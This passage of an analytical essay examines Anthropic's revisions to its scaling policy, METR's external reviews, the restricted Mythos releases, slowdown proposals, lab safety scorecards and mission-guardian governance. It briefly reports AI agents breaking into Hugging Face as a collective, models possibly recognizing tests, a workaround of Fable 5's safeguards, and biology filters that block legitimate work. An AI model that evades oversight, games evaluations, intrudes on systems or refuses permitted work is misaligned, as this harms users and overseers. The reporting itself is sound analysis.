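Version 3.0 lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its competitors and, separately, a more ambitious set that it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to manage the risks adequately. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to meet its strictest requirements alone or stop. Those requirements are now recommendations, and Anthropic has to explain publicly where its own safeguards fall short of them.

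Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under the 2023 rule, a lab would have had to pause even if it was behind. There is a case for the new condition, since a leader that slows down gives up some of its lead, while slowing down may change very little if a lab is already behind. But Anthropic's own leaders decide whether the condition is met.

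The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that it grades itself on and says are not "hard commitments". One goal was to build an automated method of breaking its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that would do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who do this for rewards. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Another goal was to launch ambitious research projects on information security. Anthropic met it within weeks, which was easy because it only had to start the projects. It then set more detailed goals for them.

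Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that explains how its models could cause a catastrophe, what it is doing to prevent one, and how much risk remains. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument as numbered claims. One is that the expected harm is low from known misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developers did not intend. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. This gives critics much more to examine than a statement that a model has not reached a certain level.

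Anthropic has amended the policy four times since then. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were a weak basis for a public case for action. Second, the US government had shifted its focus from safety rules to competitiveness and economic growth. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

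Anthropic could have kept the pause rule and defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but it argued that this would have defeated the purpose. That argument is the best defence of version 3.0. When a company must pause if a test gives a certain result, and the test is ambiguous, its staff have a strong reason to interpret the result in a way that avoids a pause. Removing the requirement to pause may make their risk assessments more honest.

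Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one lab would achieve little. In a commentary on Amodei's September 2026 essay, the writer Stephen Downes passes on an earlier company statement that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world needs. That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and the promise was valuable because it did not depend on what others did.

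Calvin's complaints include the loss of the unilateral commitment, and Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. On the eve of the company's stock market listing, *The MisAnthropic Statement* went further, accusing it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety (2026), in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, called the statement's signatories a "rare coalition". They include Nate Soares, who heads an institute that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster, and a co-founder of the competing lab xAI. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's branding is misleading and still disagree about what it should have done.

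Anthropic announced version 3.0 with a long explanation of what had gone wrong, so calling that change quiet is unfair. The description is fairer for the 2025 change on insiders, which the company made in a footnote, though it also recorded the change on its website.

In a narrow sense, Anthropic did not break the pause rule, because the policy was voluntary and the company used its power to amend it before any model had triggered a pause. But such a rule is only useful if it still applies when following it becomes difficult. Anthropic kept the rule while the required safeguards were practical and withdrew it when it expected that they would not be. The rule therefore did not help anyone who relied on it to restrain the company at the most dangerous stage.

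The study of mission drift suggests looking at whether changes to a company's rules mostly make launches easier. The main amendments point both ways.

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Six months between tests instead of three; exit if competitors are reckless | |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
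| 2.2 (May 2025) | Theft protections cover fewer insiders | |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No duty to pause alone | Risk reports, public goals and some external review |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external review and must approve the reviewers |

Anthropic has mostly relaxed its rules about what it must do and tightened those about what it must disclose. Disclosure takes work and can be embarrassing, but it has not stopped a launch. The changes look more like drift than learning from evidence, since the main stricter limit Anthropic has set on its own conduct is the new weapons threshold in version 2.1.

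### External review and the research threshold

Under version 3.0, independent experts must review a Risk Report in certain circumstances. They must know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest, and they see the report with few or no redactions. The evaluator METR carried out the most revealing review so far, which covered the August report's section on automated AI research.

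In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic let an outside reviewer say this publicly two weeks before the largest stock market listing in history, which is a point in favour of the new system.

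METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From mid-August to late October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

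METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the report's reasoning. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers speed up. This is a real safety concern, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason.

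On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its policy at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. It based this on the company's overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On November 9, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the November 9 statement was about a single model, while the prospectus was describing where the research is heading.

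This finding means that the loss of the pause rule had practical consequences. The 2025 versions of the policy had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, and crossing it would have required safeguards stronger than ASL-3. Anthropic never finished defining those safeguards. If the old policy had stayed in force, the company would probably have had to produce them within months or stop training more powerful models. The new policy allowed it to report the threshold to investors and go ahead with the listing nine days later.

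### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's defenders can point to decisions that cost it money. In the best-known case, in April 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software security flaws. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations instead of selling it to everyone, so that those organizations could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

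Sceptics suspected a publicity stunt, because announcing that a product is too powerful to sell is effective advertising. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt guessed that the truth lay somewhere between "the greatest marketing hype ever" and appropriate caution. People in the industry had told him that the model was good and useful but not magical. The publicity may have been welcome, but the danger was real. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

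Later events are somewhat more consistent with caution than with marketing. When Anthropic released the next version in June, it still limited the full model, Mythos 5, to organizations it had vetted. The general public got Fable 5, which had extra safeguards and passed requests to a weaker model when it detected possible misuse. Paying customers dislike such restrictions, and a company interested only in attention could have dropped them once it had the headlines. But within days someone found a way around the safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic temporarily shut off access to both models.

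But a purely commercial company might also have held Mythos Preview back. If criminals had used it to attack hospitals or banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits, regulation and the loss of large customers, many of whom benefited from early access. Safety and long-term profit both favoured a delay of about two months. The decision therefore shows that Anthropic will give up some immediate sales, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would accept a permanent loss of profit for the sake of safety.

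The restriction also limited sales but not development. Anthropic had a stronger successor ready within two months, and competitors had learned from the announcement what was possible. Holding back a finished model helps defenders prepare but does little to slow the race.

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei named several other decisions that had significant downsides for Anthropic. The company supported California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, refuses to sell to companies based in China, came into conflict with the US Department of War, and recently gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. It also blocks biological questions so aggressively that the filters interfere with legitimate work. Amodei acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions had significant downsides and doesn't see a scheme behind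 any of them, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Some of the decisions are easier to explain commercially than others. Amodei's list also includes support for limits on AI chip exports, which hamper Chinese competitors as well as reducing risk. The biological filters are harder to explain commercially, because they inconvenience customers every day to prevent an attack that may never come. Together, these decisions are good evidence that the safety mission still affects what Anthropic does, but none of them had slowed the development of its models before the autumn of 2026.

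### The call to slow down

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition for slower AI development. They acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Pressure grew in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. Researchers had left AI labs with similar warnings before, but this time important staff members still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that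 AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Their willingness to speak is somewhat reassuring about the company's culture, particularly as OpenAI's former employees describe colleagues who are afraid to do so. It also means that people with inside knowledge were dissatisfied with the safeguards that had replaced the pause rule.

A few days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He noted that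 milder incidents had occurred at Anthropic too.

Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the risks from them. If he is right, Anthropic had a binding promise to pause during the years when a pause would have been least useful, and gave it up a few months before he decided slowing down was necessary.

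His plan has three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators ongoing access, and it is the only step Anthropic committed to. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because competition law may forbid such agreements. The third is coordination with authoritarian states. Committing only to the first step is consistent with the reasoning behind version 3.0, that serious restraint has to be collective, and it also allowed the company to call for a slowdown without yet slowing its own work.

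METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its speed doesn't prove that the company ignored its own advice, though it made the call look hypocritical to some. METR compared the autumn of 2026 with a year earlier, and its study ended about six weeks after the essay appeared. Anthropic could have started to slow down in September and still have been moving much faster than in 2025.

### From the listing-day pledge to a 14-day wait

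On November 19, shortly before ringing the Nasdaq opening bell, Amodei made a new promise, NPR reported. He said Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, spending "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. It would not give in to business or political pressure.

Taken literally, this pledge goes further than the scaling policy because it covers training and makes no exception for competitors. But Amodei did not say how much confidence Anthropic would need or who would decide whether it had enough. The 2023 rule at least tied a pause to particular capabilities and safeguards, so outsiders could argue about whether the company had complied. Anthropic also has not written the pledge into its policy, which it has not amended since July.

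The same day, Amodei used a driving comparison to explain to CNBC what he had in mind. He said AI had made it possible to drive at 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and Anthropic had decided to "only drive at 90" and spend the rest of its new capacity on building models in the right way (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). By this comparison, pacing still means going 50% faster than before. If 60 represents the speed of a year earlier, METR's estimate would have put Anthropic at about 120 in October.

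Eleven days after the listing, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

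Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that once AI is improving itself, it needs six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add at most 12 weeks. The proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei thinks could make a large difference. Both delays would be shorter in practice, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. By Amodei's own reasoning, then, the voluntary wait is a demonstration rather than a solution, and he does call it a first small step.

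Others object to the plan even in its stronger form. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes it as a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He considers an international agreement necessary because the United States is not that far ahead of China, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to help negotiate one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions the company's underlying strategy. Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and he considers those practices far from sufficient. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz thinks this weakens the case for staying in front.

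The six-week delay is the first time Anthropic has announced that it is holding back a model's development, rather than its release, for the sake of pacing, and no rule required it to. Parekh cites a Reuters report that the shares, which had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is poor evidence of the financial cost of restraint, and investors may have expected the delay to have little effect on sales. Companies also postpone training runs because chips arrive late or research is unfinished, so the announcement alone is not enough to establish that Anthropic gave anything up. The evaluators now working inside the company could find out whether it did and publish the answer, if Anthropic lets them.

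## How labs founded for safety compare with other AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic get better marks for safety than most other AI developers, but Google is close behind. When OpenAI and Anthropic revise their safety policies, they weaken their promises more often than their main competitors do. Every developer faces competition and ambiguous test results, so these two labs' lapses are evidence against the value of a safety mission only if companies without one behave just as well.

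### Three scorecards

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings and sent them a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six areas, among them risk assessment, current harms and governance. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence.

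*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relied less on judgement. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models, and answered them using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every question separately and agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

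*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 scaling policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments earned more credit than phrases like "we may consider". The paper scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pause rule.

| Company | Safety index, 2026 (A = 4.0) | White House commitments | Scaling policy |
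|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 83% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 77% (all of Google) | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 67% | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | Did not sign | No policy |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | Did not sign | No policy |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | Did not sign | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | Did not sign | No policy |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places on all three scorecards. On the White House commitments, however, Anthropic leads Google by only one question out of 30, and OpenAI leads it by two. Microsoft, which was not founded to make AI safe, scored 73 percent. The two labs lead by much more on scaling policies, but both score well below the 54 percent that a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

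The index also gives credit for a company's legal structure, which makes it slightly circular as a test of whether founding a lab for safety improves its conduct. But if we average the published letter grades without governance, Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks only from about 0.6 points to about 0.5, and the order of the companies stays the same.

### What the scores measure

All three scorecards mostly measure what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for safeguards that a company kept secret, and they gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other actions undermined those steps. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms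 prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

What companies do can also differ from what they promise in writing. xAI's policy committed it to sharing its safety test results, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. Few outsiders check whether companies follow their policies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standard external audits.

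This way of scoring probably favours OpenAI and Anthropic, which employ many people who like to write about AI risk. Anthropic also published the first scaling policy, so its competitors are judged on a type of document it introduced. The scores may also be unfair to Chinese developers, because they work under a regulatory system that relies less on companies publishing their own rules. The index's experts thought the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected that system.

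The index's grades for current harms come closest to measuring results, since they cover how models perform on safety tests and what harm the models have reportedly done. Anthropic got a B−, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C. Z.ai and Alibaba failed on risk assessment but got a C− for current harms, above Meta's D−. A company's paperwork can therefore be a misleading guide to how its products behave. But these grades are weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because a developer can make today's model polite and hard to misuse without knowing how to control a much more capable successor.

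Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade for managing extreme risks from future AI, a D+. The experts found that even the leading companies had no explicit strategy for keeping such systems under control. The two companies scored above the others mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

### Who weakened their promises

A single score shows how strong a policy is, but not whether the company will keep it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through 12 revisions of safety policies at seven companies. About three quarters of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The table totals Zhu's counts for five of the companies. The last column gives the share of all significant changes that the company's own account of the revision did not mention, even in general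 terms.

| Company | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New commitments | Changes left out of the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 10 | 24% |
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 48 | 24% |
| xAI | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 17 | 19 | 27% |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 | 42% |

When OpenAI and Anthropic changed an existing commitment, they weakened it about nine times out of ten. Google DeepMind did so a little more than half the time and Meta slightly less than half. Counting new commitments as improvements does not change this ranking. In one example of a weakened commitment, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version of its policy kept only an optional clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI listed 12 changes without mentioning this one.

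These counts make the two labs look somewhat worse than they are. They treat every change as equally important, and they leave out most of Anthropic's smaller revisions, including the one that added a weapons threshold in 2025. Labs that start with stronger promises also have more to take back. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's policy after the revision that Zhu traced, and it still came second in their comparison. The index's experts gave Anthropic the best grade for its policy even after the company dropped the pause rule.

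Versions of Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of coding and most of the checks. Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no second person coded the changes independently. The coding may be biased in Anthropic's favour, but the results are not flattering to the company.

Anthropic is more open about its changes. It has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, which none of the other companies has done. But it did not do this for version 3.0, its largest revision, and its announcement did not mention 27 of the 86 significant changes, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

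According to the Future of Life Institute, the four leading American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have each weakened or dropped a promise to pause if their models became too dangerous. One of the experts for the institute's index thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The timing gives this some support, since OpenAI added an exception for reckless competitors six months after Anthropic did. But all four companies were under the same competitive pressure and might have retreated anyway. Still, anyone who credits Anthropic's example for the spread of scaling policies should also hold it partly responsible for the retreat.

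### Staff, research and computing power

Spending on safety would be a more direct measure of a company's priorities than its policies, but the scorecards contain little information about it. When asked in the index's questionnaire how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving numbers. Only Z.ai gave a figure, reporting more than ten people on a team that works on the safety of current products. None of the index's 37 headings covers the share of computing power that goes to safety, so the index could not have reflected OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the promised computing power.

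The Future of Life Institute counted publications on extreme risks, such as papers on how to oversee very capable models. From 2023 to May 2026, Anthropic published 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28 and Meta 9. Alibaba published 4, while xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai published none. OpenAI's annual count fell from 12 in 2024 to 9 in 2025, after it disbanded the Superalignment team. Anthropic's rose from 11 to 20 over the same period.

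Anthropic's safety research output is good evidence of serious effort, especially since it is much smaller than Google. OpenAI's output is harder to attribute to its mission, because Google DeepMind published more. The counts do not show what share of each company's research concerns safety, because the institute did not count papers on making models more capable. They also exclude unpublished work.

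Companies can also fund safety research outside their own labs. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to an international fund for independent research, and Google DeepMind's own fund gives $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship and gives some researchers free use of its models. The institute found no comparable funding programme at Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies. These sums are evidence of goodwill, but they are tiny compared with what frontier labs spend on computing.

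Safety staff also need the authority to intervene. Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence that each company's trust and safety team, which deals with the misuse of its products, had enough resources or power to act on risks. They found such evidence for Google and the start-up Inflection, but not for OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Google DeepMind's bid for independence

Google DeepMind is hard to contrast with OpenAI and Anthropic because its founders had similar worries about AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Legg had already written about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Google never announced who sat on the board, so outsiders could not judge whether it had any influence.

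DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. The combined organization now builds Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT.

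DeepMind offers a rough test of what formal protection adds to a safety mission, because its founders take the risks seriously but nobody outside Google's management has the power to put safety ahead of profit. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether any internal body could stop a launch without the executives' agreement. Its experts gave DeepMind a C− for governance, compared with a C for OpenAI and a B for Anthropic.

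In the other five areas, Google DeepMind's grades matched OpenAI's or were one step lower. OpenAI's nonprofit control seems to have made little difference to the practices that the index measures. One explanation is that the beliefs of a lab's leaders and researchers affect its everyday conduct more than its legal structure does. Another is that Google can pay for good safety work with its advertising revenue, while OpenAI has to keep raising money. Legal structure might still matter in a crisis, if a lab's leaders want to launch a model and someone else has to stop them, but the index does not measure this.

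### Safe Superintelligence's plan to sell nothing

Ilya Sutskever took a different approach after he left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company's only goal and only planned product is a safe superintelligence. It intended to release nothing before then, so that it would not have to keep up with competitors' launches. SSI published no research in its first two years, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心.

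Under this plan, SSI doesn't need customers yet, but it still depends on investors. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that the company had raised $7 billion by the summer of 2026. In July, Nvidia announced a further investment, which the press put at $5 billion, meant to increase SSI's computing power tenfold within a year. A Chinese report, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026), adds that SSI had no revenue and did not intend to sell AI products in the near future, and that Nvidia had studied SSI's secret research before agreeing to the deal.

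Patient investors probably put less pressure on a lab than customers who want a better product every few months, but they still expect a return. In August 2026 the fund manager Gavin Baker said that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Releasing a model before reaching its goal would be a large change of plan for SSI, much like when OpenAI began selling its technology in 2019.

SSI also shows how much the scorecards depend on disclosure. The index leaves SSI out because it covers companies that have released highly capable models. If the experts had graded SSI, it would have failed in most areas, because for a long time its website had little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. Without more disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether it is the most careful developer in the industry or one of the least careful. Secrecy also has another drawback. In Fudenberg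 and Koh's model of a race, restraint is harder to sustain when a lab can hide its progress.

### Does a safety mission predict better conduct?

The comparisons modestly support the idea that a safety mission improves a lab's conduct. The evidence is stronger for Anthropic, which has the best overall grade in the index, the most safety papers and the highest-scoring policy. OpenAI is ahead of most developers, but apart from its written policy, it is only slightly ahead of Google. Neither lab's mission seems to have made its promises last longer.

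Even this modest conclusion rests on very few companies. Besides their purpose, the labs founded for safety differ from the others because they are among the richest and most closely watched developers, with the most capable models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent on the White House commitments, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Four of the six are Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, so being a large, leading developer probably explains much of the gap.

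A company's current leaders may also matter more than its origins. In the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI scored 1.17 and Meta 1.10. Seven months later, Meta had risen to 1.32 and xAI had fallen to 0.65, although neither had changed its founding purpose. Elon Musk, who started xAI, had earlier helped found OpenAI because he feared what AI might do, but xAI still does not have a good safety record.

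A lab can be more careful than all its competitors and still raise the total risk by making them hurry, as the race models show. None of the scorecards measures this effect, so even a much larger gap between the labs would not show whether OpenAI and Anthropic have made the world safer. The index that gives Anthropic its highest grade also describes the company as having "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race", and both judgements could be correct.

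Influence between labs makes the scores harder to interpret. If Anthropic's example led Google to test its models more carefully, the gap between their scores would shrink, and the scorecards would understate the good Anthropic had done. But if competition from Anthropic led Google to cut its testing short, the gap would grow, and Anthropic would look better by comparison because of harm it had helped cause.

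## Trusts and foundations with power over investors

OpenAI and Anthropic both prepared for a dispute between safety and profit by creating a mission guardian, a person or body that investors do not choose and that can put a company's mission above profit. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The foundation has much more formal power because it can stop a launch directly and investors cannot abolish it. The trust acts mainly by choosing directors and would probably lose a dispute with Anthropic's founders.

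### The OpenAI Foundation

The foundation is a nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe such guardians as "answerable to nobody but themselves". That slightly overstates the foundation's independence, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California can take its directors to court.

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's for-profit company and can veto major transactions. Its Safety and Security Committee can block any company action "relating to safety and security", as Fried and Reiter explain in a summary of their paper. When the company's directors decide a safety question, they must ignore investors' interests. This goes further than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh those interests in every decision. A director who voted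 to release a dangerous model because OpenAI needed the revenue would breach a duty.

The usefulness of the committee's veto depends largely on what counts as a safety question. Halting a launch because a model failed its tests clearly counts. But OpenAI's reported refusal to give its Superalignment team the promised chips could have looked like an ordinary budget decision, and the veto does little to prevent many small decisions of that kind.

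OpenAI accepted these terms in October 2025 as part of its agreement with the two attorneys general, so investors cannot vote them away. The company could still ask for easier terms. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised by such a request if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. The attorneys general would then have to decide whether to refuse one of the most valuable companies in the country.

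The foundation is also less separate from the company than it sounds, because by May 2026 it had appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board. The people meant to restrain the business therefore also oversee it, much as the five commissioners of the US Atomic Energy Commission supervised both reactor development and reactor safety. One advantage is that the foundation's directors learn about the company's plans early, but they also approve the budgets and sales targets that a delay would disrupt.

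### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. It owns a single Class T share, which pays nothing and which the trustees cannot sell. Anthropic wanted the trustees to have as little financial interest in the company as possible. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that it would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board.

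According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the trust generally elects and removes that majority, four of seven directors. But *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the trust chooses only three directors by itself. It nominates the fourth, and nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Anthropic expects its founders to control.

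Shareholders choose the other three directors, and the founders hold a majority of the shareholder vote. A company owned by seven of Anthropic's co-founders holds a special Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group, according to Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026). The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their financial stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's holding at about 2 percent of the company.

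Public investors get one vote per share, and Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares with no vote. Selling more shares to the public does not reduce the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They can also lose control temporarily if most of them can't agree on how to vote, because their share then generally follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

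The trust has no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management, but the company's scaling policy gives it one direct veto. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and another officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed. If their case relies heavily on arguing that other companies' models already make the risk unavoidable, both the board and the trust must approve it.

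This veto is a useful safeguard because it covers one of the most tempting excuses for a risky launch. But Anthropic can amend the policy, and management could avoid the veto by giving a different justification for the launch.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | Its own directors | Its own trustees |
| Company directors it appoints | All | Three of seven, plus a fourth with a committee's consent |
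| What it can block | Major transactions and any action on safety or security | Risk assessments that rely heavily on competitors' risks |
| Who can weaken or end its power | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | Founders and employees together |

The trust's majority depends on filling its fourth seat. If the nominating committee rejected every candidate, the seat would stay empty and the board would have three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October 2026 and that the chief executive could break a tied vote. If that rule still applied after the listing, a vacancy would give management the majority.

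Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Trustees with a background in corporate governance might be good at spotting a conflict of interest but reluctant to overrule engineers on whether a model is dangerous.

### Ben & Jerry's and guardians who do too much

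Few companies have tried anything similar. Foundations control some large businesses, but Fried and Reiter argue that these are poor precedents. The Hershey Company and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but their foundations' goals rarely conflict with profit, while Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors. Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier company where guardians could override investors for the sake of a mission that conflicted sharply with profit, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

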